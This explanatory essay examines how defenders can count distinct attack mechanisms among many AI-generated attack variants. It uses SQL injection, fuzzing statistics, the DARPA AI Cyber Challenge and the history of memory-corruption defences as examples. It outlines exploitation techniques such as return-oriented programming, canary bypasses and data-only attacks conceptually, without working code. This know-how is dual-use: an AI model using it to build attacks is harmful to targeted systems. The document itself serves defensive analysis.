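# Surface diversity and mechanism diversity in AI-generated attacks

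## When two attacks count as the same kind

A collection of attacks on computer systems has surface diversity when the attacks differ in wording, code, encoding or structure. It has mechanism diversity when they depend on different flaws, or different false assumptions, in the target. A language model can rewrite an attack thousands of times with little effort from the attacker, so defenders now learn less from a bare count of attacks than they used to. If ten thousand AI-made variants arrive in a week, the defender needs to know how many mechanisms they use. Each mechanism may need its own repair, but that repair may stop every variant that shares it.

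A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific system that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working program or input that uses one or more vulnerabilities to get what the attacker wants. A weakness class is a general type of mistake that programmers make repeatedly, and individual vulnerabilities are instances of it. The public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives an identifier to each flaw in a particular product, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE, describes the weakness classes. There are far fewer classes than vulnerabilities. Version 5.0 of the CWE, released on 28 October 2026, lists 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), whereas MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) drew on 39,080 CVE records for one annual ranking.

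Antivirus programs have traditionally worked below both of these levels, using signatures. A signature describes one known attack, such as a pattern matching the bytes of a particular malicious file. Attackers responded with polymorphism, the automatic mutation of a malicious program into a version that does the same thing with different bytes. Machine-made surface diversity is therefore older than language models. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of how attackers direct their malware, cites a report from the antivirus firm Kaspersky of more than two unique malicious samples per second, and attributes this largely to polymorphism. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) predicts that language models will make signatures much harder to build, because they can rewrite code without the predefined rules that even sophisticated mutation engines often follow.

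### SQL injection, level by level

SQL injection is an old attack on programs that query a database in the language SQL. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes a vulnerable program as one that reads the user's input, checks it badly for characters that have a special meaning in SQL, inserts it into a query and sends the query to the database server, which carries it out. A user who types the right special characters can end the data early and add commands. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the catalogue entry for SQL injection, shows several hostile inputs to the same vulnerable search function. One makes the database return every row, whoever owns it. Two others, spelled differently from each other, delete the rows. An attacker can write many more such inputs by hand, or use a language model to generate them without the tedium.

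Parameterised queries, also known as prepared statements, remove the weakness that all those strings exploit. The program gives the database a command with a gap where the user's text belongs, and supplies the text separately as a value. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* notes that all the SQL code stays within the application. The database treats the user's text as data whatever characters it contains, so nobody has to foresee the strings. Filtering the input is a much weaker alternative. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, describes filters as brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often easy to bypass.

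Two attacks can differ at any of five levels:

| Level | What differs | Example from SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| Text or bytes | The characters or code of the attack | Two strings with different spacing or encoding |
| Specific vulnerability | The flaw in a particular product | One shop's search box, another shop's login page |
| Weakness class | The general type of mistake | SQL injection as against a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory |
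| Exploitation technique | What the attacker does with the flaw, and how | Reading other people's records, or deleting them |
| Violated assumption | The designers' false belief about the system | The belief that a user's text will stay data |

One technique can serve several weakness classes, and one class supports many techniques, so the levels do not form a strict hierarchy. The catalogue of weakness classes also has its own levels of abstraction. SQL injection is at the level MITRE calls "base", below a class for queries to data stores in general and above a variant specific to Hibernate, a Java library. With version 5.0, MITRE began to record the dimensions along which two related entries differ, and renamed "categories" to "groupings" because people kept confusing categories with classes.

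Attacks can match at one level, such as their text, the flaw they exploit or the class of that flaw, and differ at another. According to MITRE, attackers in 2008 compromised a large number of web servers with a single SQL injection string that exploited vulnerabilities in many different programs. More often, attackers use new text to exploit an old flaw. Sometimes the flaw is also new and only its class is old. In 2023, for example, the criminal group Cl0p used SQL injection to steal data through a file-transfer product from the company Progress. According to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024), Progress issued patches for three critical vulnerabilities between 31 May and 15 June. The industry had long known how to prevent this type of mistake. The database MySQL had offered prepared statements since 2004, and CISA and the FBI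 point out that others had classed such flaws as "unforgivable" since at least 2007. Two analysts could agree on all the facts of this attack, yet one may call it novel and the other twenty years out of date. Many disputes about whether an AI has found something new are similar, and they are easier to resolve once both sides specify which level they mean.

### Sameness relative to a defence

For a defender, it is most useful to group attacks by the repair that stops them. In this sense, two attacks share a mechanism if one change to the target stops both for the same reason. The reason matters because some changes stop attacks that work in different ways. Unplugging a web server stops every attack on it, and deleting its comment box stops both SQL injection through that box and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a hostile script in a web page. Both changes work by blocking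 access, so they don't show that the attacks have anything in common beyond needing a way to reach the target.

Software testers use almost the same definition. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues (2018) studied fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to software and watch for crashes. They treated two crashing inputs as the same bug if one suitably minimal fix stops both crashes. To apply this test, they took an old version of cxxfilt, a small programmers' utility, built 812 successive versions spanning years of repairs, and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on each version to find which repair stopped each crash. Nine repairs accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs.

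Counting methods that take less work greatly overcounted the bugs in the same data. Grouping the inputs by which parts of the code they ran gave 57,044 "unique" crashes. Grouping them by the last three functions on the call stack, the list of functions in progress when the program crashed, gave 595. About 16% of the call-stack groups also mixed inputs from different bugs, so a tester who kept one input per group could have thrown away a real bug as a duplicate.

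The same problem affects bugs found by AI. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models find bugs, identifies each crash by its fault type and up to three function names, so one defect that a model reaches by different routes may count several times. The benchmark's designers accept this because tracing every crash to its cause by hand is impractical. *GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn crash reports into lists of numbers, and a clustering program then groups the reports whose lists are close together. In a test on more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 targets, caused by 50 known bugs, it grouped crashes noticeably better than earlier methods. Similarity between reports is still only a proxy for the real test, which is to fix a bug and see which crashes stop.

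The CVE Program also counts flaws by repair. A draft from the CVE Program (2016) proposed assigning identifiers according to whether flaws can be fixed independently, replacing the older test of vulnerability type. The *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) keep that approach. If a buffer overflow happens only when an arithmetic overflow happens first, the pair is one vulnerability. Evading an inherently imperfect detector normally doesn't count as a vulnerability, so ten thousand rewritten files that evade a virus scanner would add nothing to the count. An assigner should issue one identifier when it is unclear whether two issues can be fixed separately, but two when it is unclear whether two products share the faulty code. The program leaves the level of abstraction to the assigner's judgment and expects disputes about it.

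Some of that disagreement is unavoidable, because the answer depends on which changes a defender can make. A company that owns its source code can switch a query to parameters, which turns ten thousand strings aimed at that query into one problem. A company that runs somebody else's program may have only an application firewall, which inspects incoming requests. MITRE recommends a firewall as an emergency measure in this case, but warns that attackers may get around it with malformed inputs that the program still accepts. For this company, the same ten thousand strings could easily be dozens of problems. Groups can also be too broad. Cross-site scripting and SQL injection are one kind of attack in the sense that both violate the assumption that a user's text stays data, but they need different repairs, because parameterised queries do nothing against cross-site scripting.

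Some attacks depend on what MITRE calls a composite, in which several weaknesses must be present together and removing any one of them stops the attack or sharply reduces the risk. The standard example is symlink following, in which an attacker redirects a program to the wrong file by exploiting a predictable file name, loose permissions and a gap in timing. Suppose that attack X needs weaknesses A and B, attack Y needs B and C, and attack Z needs C and D. Repairing B stops X and Y, and repairing C stops Y and Z, but neither repair stops both X and Z. Attacks therefore can't always be sorted into separate groups by shared mechanism. The defender wants the smallest number of changes that together stop every attack, which here is two.

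### The cost of each answer

Let N be the number of variants and K the number of mechanisms behind them, counted in that way. A per-instance defence, such as a file signature, blocks one known attack at a cost of c, so blocking all N variants costs N × c. A class-level defence blocks every attack that relies on a given mechanism, including attacks nobody has seen yet, at a cost of C, so blocking all K mechanisms costs K × C. Class-level defence is cheaper when K is smaller than N × c / C.

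Suppose, for illustration, that N = 10,000, c = $50 and C = $20,000. Ten thousand signatures cost $500,000. If the variants rely on five mechanisms, closing them costs $100,000. The two approaches cost the same at K = 25 mechanisms, and with a hundred mechanisms the class-level approach would cost $2 million, so signatures would be cheaper. At these prices, a class-level defence is cheaper when the average mechanism has more than C / c = 400 variants. In both fuzzing studies, the bugs had around 6,000 crashing inputs each. This is only weak evidence of how many variants each attack mechanism would have, because an attacker might try to avoid hitting the same bug twice and a fuzzer does not.

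Cheap generation increases N, the number of variants. With five mechanisms, the class-level approach breaks even at 2,000 variants. Each additional variant adds $50 to the cost of the variant-by-variant approach but doesn't change the cost of the class-level one.

An average can hide an uneven spread, however. In the cxxfilt experiment, three of the nine bugs produced about 98% of the crashing inputs, and one bug produced only two inputs. Suppose that the 10,000 variants come from 30 mechanisms, which is past the break-even point, but that five of the 30 account for 9,500 variants. Closing those five costs $100,000, and writing signatures for the remaining 500 variants costs $25,000. The total is a quarter of the price of signatures alone and far below the $600,000 for closing all 30. So the defender needs to know both how many mechanisms there are and how the variants are spread across them,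 and has to estimate both from the attacks seen so far, which may not include the rare kinds.

The model assumes that class-level defences work completely, but few do. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) warns that some parts of an SQL query cannot take parameters, and MITRE's entry for the Hibernate variant warns that prepared statements can remain vulnerable if the programmer does not bind the variables. If a defence stops only a share q of the variants and the defender handles the rest one at a time, the total cost becomes K × C + (1 − q) × N × c, and the break-even point falls from 25 mechanisms to 25 × q. At 90% coverage, the cost for five mechanisms rises from $100,000 to $150,000, still well below the cost of handling every variant one at a time. Failure to adopt these defences does more damage than their technical gaps. Spending C protects only the organisation that spends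 it, and many have not done so. Two decades after MySQL introduced prepared statements, SQL injection ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page for this one class lists 27,730 vulnerability records, though some may be duplicates.

The sums also omit false alarms, which can occur when a firewall rejects legitimate requests. MITRE gives the example of a customer named O'Reilly, whose apostrophe has a special meaning in SQL. A filter that removes the apostrophe reduces the risk of injection but records the wrong name. Parameterised queries store the name correctly, so SQL injection is a favourable example for class-level defence. Where the only broad defence is a detector that must infer intent, the harm from wrongly blocking users could exceed C.

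The formula also assumes that both defences are ready on the same day and that K stays fixed, although attackers who lose one mechanism may look for another, as they did when operating systems gained memory protections. A defender can often write a signature within hours, while converting every query in a large codebase may take months, and the attacks continue in the meantime. The file-transfer thefts of 2023 affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to figures from the security firm Emsisoft, reported by Security Boulevard. The gap between $100,000 and $500,000 is small compared with losses of that size, and a defender under active attack will usually do better to pay for both defences, using signatures until the class-level repair is ready.

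## Estimating how many kinds of attack remain unseen

A defender who has sorted a collection of attacks by mechanism still doesn't know how many mechanisms the collection missed. Ecologists have the same problem with species. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, wanted to know how many new species he would find in another two years of trapping. The statistical methods developed to answer such questions also apply to attacks, if each attack is treated as a trapped animal and each mechanism as a species.

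### A thousand attacks and forty-one mechanisms

Suppose a defender collects 1,000 attacks and finds that 960 share one mechanism, while each of the other 40 has a mechanism of its own. The collection contains 41 kinds, but that count depends heavily on how many attacks the defender collected, so it is a poor basis for comparing collections of different sizes. Rarefaction corrects for size by calculating how many kinds a smaller random subset would contain on average. A random 100 of these attacks would certainly include the common mechanism, and each of the 40 rare ones would have a one-in-ten chance of appearing, so the subset would contain an average of 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5 kinds. If a colleague had collected only 100 attacks and found 12 kinds, the colleague's collection would be more diverse.

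The same calculation gives 21 kinds for a subset of 500 and 41 for the full 1,000. These figures rise in a straight line with the number of attacks, so further attacks would probably keep adding kinds at about the same rate.

The Good-Turing estimate of that rate is f₁/N, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and N is the number of attacks. Here, the estimated chance that the next attack is of a new kind is 40/1,000, or 4%. The reasoning is that any attack in the collection could have arrived last. It would then have been new only if no other attack shared its mechanism, which is true of 40 of the 1,000. Alan Turing devised the estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and his assistant I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details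 and nobody has recovered them.

If the draws are independent, the chance that 100 further attacks include no new kind is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7%, so the chance of at least one new kind is about 98%. The 4% estimate is uncertain. *NOVA* (2026), a study of the limits of discovery by AI, gives error bounds that shrink roughly as 1/√N, which for 1,000 attacks is about three percentage points. But even if the true chance were only 2%, 100 further attacks would still include a new kind 87% of the time.

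The effective number of kinds instead measures how concentrated the collection is. Ecologists calculate it with a family of formulas called Hill numbers. If pᵢ is the share of attacks that belong to kind i, the Hill number of order q is (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)). Order 0 counts the kinds and ignores their shares. Order 1, the limit as q approaches 1, equals exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) and weights each kind by its share. Order 2 equals 1/Σ pᵢ² and gives rare kinds even less weight. The sum Σ pᵢ² is the chance that two attacks picked at random share a mechanism, which here is 92%. The effective number is about 1.4 at order 1 and 1.1 at order 2, so for most purposes the collection can be treated as having one kind of attack.

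| Collection of 1,000 attacks | Kinds seen | Effective number, order 1 | Effective number, order 2 | Kinds expected in a random 100 | Estimated chance that the next attack is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960 of one kind, 40 one-offs | 41 | 1.37 | 1.09 | 5 | 4% |
| 960 of one kind, two kinds with 20 each | 3 | 1.22 | 1.08 | 2.8 | about 0% |
| 41 kinds, equally common | 41 | 41 | 41 | 38 | about 0% |

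Attacks can therefore use mostly one mechanism even when a new one will soon appear. The collection with 40 one-offs and the collection with two groups of 20 have almost the same effective number at order 2, but only the first contains evidence that new mechanisms will appear. In the cost model, the effective number indicates how much a defender gains by closing the most common mechanism, and the Good-Turing estimate indicates how soon the number of mechanisms will rise.

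Estimating the total number of kinds is much harder. A standard method, Chao1, adds roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of kinds seen, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. In the worked example f₂ is zero, so the formula gives no finite estimate. If two of the 40 odd attacks had shared a mechanism, the estimated total would be about 760 kinds. With two such pairs, it would be about 360. This estimate is too unstable for a defender to base a budget on, since reclassifying two attacks can halve it. The chance that the next attack is of a new kind changes little in the same cases, falling from 4% to 3.8% with one pair and 3.6% with two.

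### Fuzzers, oracles and repeated crashes

Fuzzing is a good way to test these statistics, because a fuzzer draws millions of samples and later repairs to the program reveal how many bugs those samples triggered. Most modern fuzzers start from a few valid files, change them at random and run the program on the results. A coverage-guided fuzzer such as American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) also keeps any altered file that reaches new code and makes further changes to it.

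A fuzzer needs an oracle, an automatic check for whether an input has caused a real failure. The simplest oracle checks whether the program crashed, but a program can read past the end of an array without crashing. Testers therefore build the program with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. The count leaves out any failure the oracle can't detect, so any estimate of unseen kinds covers only the kinds that the oracle could detect.

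Somebody still has to group the failures that the oracle reports by bug. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues explain why automatic grouping goes wrong. Suppose a faulty function corrupts some text and a second, correct function crashes when it tries to print that text. If two parts of the program call the faulty function, a label made from the last five functions on the call stack will split this one bug in two. A label made from only the last two functions may merge it with an unrelated bug that corrupts the same text. No single depth is right for every program. In their data, 57,142 crashing inputs came from nine identified bugs. With three functions per label, one of these bugs had 362 different labels, while another had a single label for all 568 of its inputs. The rarest bug shared both of its labels with other bugs. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers that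 test device firmware, describes the same two errors in tools still in use.

These errors matter a great deal for the Good-Turing estimate, because it depends entirely on the kinds seen once. AFL saved each of the 57,142 inputs because it classified the input as unique within its run. If each input counts as its own kind, the next crash is almost certain to be new, according to the estimate. If the inputs are sorted by bug, the estimated chance of a new kind falls below 0.01%, because the only kinds seen once are four inputs whose apparent repairs Klees and colleagues couldn't explain. Part of this gap arises because AFL discards repeats before saving, so the saved inputs aren't a random sample. A security company would make the same mistake if it removed duplicates from its attack logs before counting kinds.

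The nine bugs have an effective number of about 3.0 at order 1 and 2.6 at order 2. Every 24-hour run found the three most common bugs, but no run found more than five of the other six. Another 98 inputs still crashed the newest version of the program, so it had at least one bug besides these nine. The number of crashes was also a poor guide to the number of bugs. A faster variant of AFL produced far more "unique" crashes than the original but found only slightly more bugs per run, and the difference in bugs narrowly missed statistical significance.

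### The rising price of a new kind

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) works out the analogy between fuzzing and ecology in full. Inputs are individuals, and the tester decides what counts as a species, for example a path through the code. In one demonstration, Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and had reached 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reach a new path was 447 in 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. At AFL's speed, that meant a new path about every minute and a half. After 24 hours, the estimated chance had fallen almost tenfold, and a new path would take about 15 minutes.

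AFL displays the time since it last discovered a new path, which would have misled a tester at both 12 and 24 hours. The display showed 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark, when discoveries were still frequent, and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, when they had become rare. This measure depends on a single event, and Böhme found that it could swing by four orders of magnitude within seconds.

AFL tried 973 million inputs over the week, and none crashed the program. A tester could ordinarily conclude very little from this, but Böhme's framework at least puts an upper limit on the remaining risk. Böhme counts a path that crashes as a separate species from one that doesn't. Any first crash would therefore be a new species, so the chance of a first crash can't exceed the chance of finding a new species.

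Estimates of the total were less accurate here too. At 24 hours AFL had found about 5,100 paths. The Chao1 estimator gave this as 97.9% of all the paths AFL could reach, which implies a total of about 5,200, but by the end of the week AFL had found 5,392. Across six programs and 8.2 months of computing time, Böhme found that the estimates grew more accurate as the number of inputs increased. Researchers haven't settled how far to trust these estimates, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a new way to test their reliability in fuzzing. Statisticians are still improving the underlying method. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) notes that the Good–Turing approach helps most with rare items, so users must choose a threshold above which to use plain frequencies instead, and it proposes an estimator that performs better.

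In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that each new vulnerability took exponentially more machines or time than the one before, but that twice as many machines could find the known ones again in half the time. In tests on 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, the number of additional vulnerabilities found rose by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of the machines.

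A simple model explains why. A kind with probability p per input will probably appear once the fuzzer has tried about 1/p inputs. Suppose the most common kind has a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. A thousand inputs will then reveal about 10 kinds, a million about 20 and a billion about 30. If AI-made attacks followed this pattern, using AI to generate a thousand times as many variants would add only about ten mechanisms, which would strongly favour defences that block whole mechanisms.

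Böhme and Falk imagine a company whose fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, stop finding bugs. The company rents 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find five more in a month, and might find fewer.

This evidence is limited because Böhme and Falk only simulated the extra machines for most of their fuzzers. They divided the times in recorded runs, so that a discovery after 64 minutes on one machine counted as a discovery after one minute on 64. This assumption directly implies that old bugs are easy to find again, but not that new bugs are hard to find. The simulation probably underestimates how hard new bugs are to find, because real machines lose time sharing their results. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites independent evidence that points the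 same way, a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

The pattern also depends on a few kinds being common and many being rare. It sometimes broke in the data. On the XML library libxml2, progress followed one straight line, then unexpectedly began a second, steeper one. The most important objection came when Böhme and Falk asked security practitioners for comments. Cornelius Aschermann, a fuzzing researcher, replied that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed, since a fuzzer designed for a file's format can reach the same code with a fraction of the computing power. Better methods change the probability of finding each bug, and language models are the largest recent change of method.

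### A competition with a known number of flaws

Real software never comes with a list of its remaining flaws, so nobody can directly check an estimate of the unseen ones. The AI Cyber Challenge came close to solving this problem by planting known flaws in real open-source programs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 and asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, seven systems searched programs containing 63 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of them (86%) and repaired 43. Systems in the semifinal a year earlier had found 37% of the planted flaws.

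To learn how much of this came from AI, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran a plain fuzzer on the programs with planted flaws. They gave it 16 processor cores for up to six hours at each entry point and repeated the search three times, using almost 9,000 CPU-hours. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, with 30 of 40 in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java programs. Of the 29 flaws it missed, the AI systems together found 22, and six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16.

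Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to language models, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. Some flaws can be reached only by an input with a valid internal structure, such as a correctly compressed section or a web address in the right encoding, and random changes almost always break that structure. The models read the source code, worked out the format and wrote small programs to generate suitable inputs. The search was also narrower for 15 of the 22 flaws, which were in tasks that gave the system a recent change to the code and specified that any flaw lay in the changed part.

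The plain fuzzer's results on Java show how a low discovery rate can mislead. A tester who saw the fuzzer stop finding new flaws might have concluded that few remained, when 19 of the 23 were still undiscovered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more time or better starting files would have improved that result, but random changes had very little chance of reaching some of the missed flaws.

A known total also allows a rough test of capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. They trap and mark some animals, then trap again and count how many in the second catch are already marked. A large overlap suggests that few animals escaped both times. The fuzzer found 34 flaws and the AI systems found 54, of which 22 were new. The overlap was therefore 32, and the estimated total is 34 × 54/32, or about 57, compared with a true total of 63. An underestimate was likely because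 the AI systems contained fuzzers of their own and the two searches tended to miss the same difficult flaws. Even so, comparing two different searches gave a better indication that flaws remained unseen than the fuzzer's results alone could have given.

The competition also produced new examples of miscounting. After its main scheduling computer ran out of memory and failed, team Lacrosse's system submitted only proofs of a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them. Undercounting was harder to notice. The organisers had counted five memory overflows on different lines of one function in the networking program shadowsocks, but several systems merged them because they compared crashes too coarsely. Three systems still repaired some overflows they had not triggered, because they recognised the repeated pattern and corrected every instance. Counting flaws by the repairs they need would give five kinds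 if each line is patched separately, but only one if the function is rewritten.

Common flaws can also hide rare ones. Several flaws planted in pdfbox, a Java library for PDF files, made the program run without stopping and produced nearly identical reports, so the systems treated them as one. The most easily triggered of them also repeatedly stopped the fuzzer before it could reach the others. A tester has to repair or bypass such a flaw before the count of the remaining ones is of much use.

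Besides the planted flaws, the systems found real ones that nobody had known about. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, while Zhang and colleagues counted 25, in ten projects. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) later adapted the winning system to run outside the competition and found ten more previously unknown bugs in eight projects. All eight are tested by OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, so a great deal of random testing had missed these bugs.

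The competition measured how well the systems find new vulnerabilities of known types. They were clearly better at this than a fuzzer alone, but the results don't show whether AI finds new types of flaw. The organisers had modelled most of the 63 planted flaws on past vulnerabilities, and the full set covered 34 known weakness classes.

### Estimates that hold for one searcher

Böhme says that the statistics cover only the inputs that a particular fuzzer can generate from its starting files. *NOVA* makes the equivalent point about AI, where the Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the current generator will produce something new. The old estimate no longer applies when the generator changes.

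SQLite, a database program built into many phones and browsers, has had years of fuzzing. An AI system still found a real bug in it during the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal, according to DARPA (2024). Google's AI agent Big Sleep also found one.

The case of FFmpeg, a library that most large video services depend on, is better documented. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a flaw that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in the code for H.264, a common video format. The flaw originated in a line of code from 2003 and had been exploitable in principle for 16 years. FFmpeg divides each picture into slices and records in a table which slice owns each part of the picture. It also uses one number in that table to mean "no owner". If a picture contains an enormous number of slices, a real slice eventually receives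 that number, and the program writes outside its memory. Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per picture, so random changes to them would almost never trigger the flaw, but someone reading the code can notice that the slice counter and the table don't match.

A fuzzer that starts from ordinary videos had almost no chance of finding this flaw, so its estimate of unseen kinds could be accurate and still leave the flaw out. A language model that reads code found it in a search of several hundred runs, which cost roughly $10,000 in total and also turned up several other vulnerabilities. Only the specific vulnerability was new, since programmers have known about out-of-bounds memory writes for decades. Carlini and colleagues judged that it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

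Language models also differ in how much they find. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested seven models on the same 12 parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The best model found 116 distinct bugs and the weakest found 4. The best cost about as much to run as another that found 25. The number of bugs found in a search was almost uncorrelated with the number of functions the model inspected, which suggests that the stronger models did better mainly because they were better at analyzing the code they read. An estimate based on attacks from one of the weaker models would therefore be a poor guide to what the strongest could find in the same code. Counts of jailbreak strategies have the same limitation when they come from a single model or search method.

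### Attackers do not draw at random

The calculation that gave 98% assumed that attacks are independent draws, but real attackers copy one another and reuse what works. If the 960 similar attacks in the worked example all came from one criminal group, the defender has far fewer than 1,000 independent observations. If the police then arrest that group, almost every later attack may be of a rare or new kind. If instead the 40 one-offs came from a single research team that has finished its project, the 4% estimate would be much too high for the following month. Counting attackers or campaigns instead of individual attacks removes some of this error, though defenders often can't tell who sent each attack.

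A searcher may also avoid repeats on purpose. Carlini and colleagues told each copy of their model to concentrate on a different file, so that the copies wouldn't report the same bug hundreds of times. They also began with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Both choices are sensible for finding as many bugs as possible, but they make estimates of what remains unreliable. When searchers all work in separate places, they find nearly every kind of bug only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next find is a new kind stays near 100% until the files with bugs run out. Starting with the most promising files would also make the later ones seem to contain more bugs than they do.

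Feedback causes a different error. AFL builds on any input that reaches new code, so one lucky find can open up a whole region of a program. Most of Böhme's published forecasts for libjpeg-turbo were within a percentage point of the truth, but one made ten minutes into the run was far too low. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7% of the program's statements, and AFL reached 83.3%. An attacker who discovers a productive mechanism can build on it in the same way, so a kind of attack that appeared once last month may account for half of all attacks this month.

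Defences also change which attacks succeed and what attackers try next. Suppose the defender closes the mechanism behind the 960 attacks. If the attackers change nothing, 96% of their attempts now fail, and the rest use only rare or unseen mechanisms. Each of the 40 attacks in the collection that didn't use the common mechanism was the only example of its kind, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that a successful attack uses an unseen mechanism is 40/40, or 100%. That estimate rests on only 40 attacks, and a real collection would probably contain some repeats, but most of the successful attacks after the repair would still use mechanisms the defender had never seen. If the attackers also moved the effort they had spent on the closed mechanism to searching for others, attacks using unseen mechanisms would arrive up to 25 times as fast as before.

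## What attackers did when a whole class of attack was closed

Attackers who exploit memory corruption have repeatedly lost one mechanism and looked for another. C and C++ rely on the programmer to keep every write inside the right block of memory. A write outside that block overwrites whatever is there, and an attacker who supplies the program's input can often choose the new contents. Since the late 1990s, the makers of operating systems and compilers have closed one way of exploiting these errors after another. People did nearly all the work of both attack and defense, so this history is also a baseline for judging AI.

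### From injected code to altered data

When a program calls a function, it keeps the function's local variables in a region of memory called the stack. It also stores a return address next to them, which is the point where the processor should continue when the function ends. *A survey of Hardware-based Control Flow Integrity (CFI)* (2017) describes the original attack, in which the attacker sends more data than the function has room for. The excess contains machine code and a new return address that points to it, so the processor runs the attacker's code when the function ends. This works only if the processor will run bytes that arrived as data, nothing checks the return address, and the attacker can predict where the code will be.

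Stack canaries, which date from 1998, are meant to detect overwrites of the return address. The compiler places a value between the local variables and the return address, and the program stops if that value has changed when the function ends. By 2000, hackers had published ways around canaries, such as corrupting a pointer so that a later write skips over the canary. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) explains that some compilers add canaries only to functions that look vulnerable, such as those with arrays on the stack, because the checks slow a program down.

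With non-executable memory, each page can be writable or executable but not both, so the processor won't run any code that an attacker injects as data. The programmer known as Solar Designer released a non-executable stack for Linux in 1997 and published a way around it, called return-into-libc, the same year. Instead of injecting code, this attack sends the processor to a function already in the standard C library. By 1999, a method for Sun's Solaris system used existing code to make a region of memory executable again, then injected new code there. Shacham (2008), in *Return Oriented Programming*, dates the chaining of several library functions to 2001.

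Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, introduced return-oriented programming, which strings together many short sequences of instructions already in the target, each of which ends by passing control to the next. On the common x86 processors, Shacham found enough of these sequences to carry out any computation, which made the technique as powerful as injecting code. Removing dangerous functions from the library doesn't help, because the attack calls no functions. Changing the compiler helps little, because many of the sequences arise by accident from how x86 instructions are stored in memory. A later paper, *Return-Oriented Programming*, extended the attack to SPARC, a very different kind of processor.

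In a return-oriented attack, the attacker still needs to know where the sequences are. Address randomisation moves a program's code, libraries and stack to new addresses each time it runs. A Linux version appeared in 2001, and a bypass was published in 2002. If a second flaw reveals one address in a library, the attacker can usually work out the others, because the pieces of a library keep their distances from each other. Many exploits therefore now need at least two flaws where one used to be enough. Stone, Semrau and Sadowski (2024), in *We're All in this Together*, counted eight flaws that attackers had used against Apple's iOS in 2023, in only four attack chains.

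Control-flow integrity, first published in 2005, checks that every jump in a program goes to a destination the programmer intended. It doesn't stop data-only attacks, because they never cause a wrong jump. The attacker changes ordinary data, such as a user's identity or a configuration setting, and the program's own code then produces the wrong result. According to *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025), these attacks can get past non-executable memory, address randomisation and control-flow integrity, all of which are in commercial use. Researchers demonstrated them against real server software in 2005, a few months before the first paper on control-flow integrity. In 2016 others showed that they can also carry out arbitrary computation, and *Block Oriented Programming* (2018) automated the construction of data-only attacks.

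| Defence, with year of first version | False assumption it removed | What replaced the old attack | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable stack, 1997 | Data will never run as code | Reuse of library functions (1997), then return-oriented programming (2007) | Months for a limited replacement, 10 years for a general one |
| Stack canaries, 1998 | The return address is still the one the program stored | Corrupting other pointers, or leaking the canary (2000) | 2 years |
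| Address randomisation, 2001 | It does no harm if attackers know the memory layout | Guessing or leaking addresses (2002) | 1 year |
| Control-flow integrity, 2005 | Every jump goes where the programmer intended | Data-only attacks (2005), then arbitrary computation with data alone (2016) | None for a limited replacement, 11 years for a general one |

In both cases where a general replacement took about a decade to appear, a limited one was available almost at once. The gaps are shorter if measured from when a defence became common. Windows, for example, gained non-executable memory in 2004, three years before Shacham's paper. The dates are also publication dates, and attackers may have used a technique earlier, or ignored it for years because something easier still worked.

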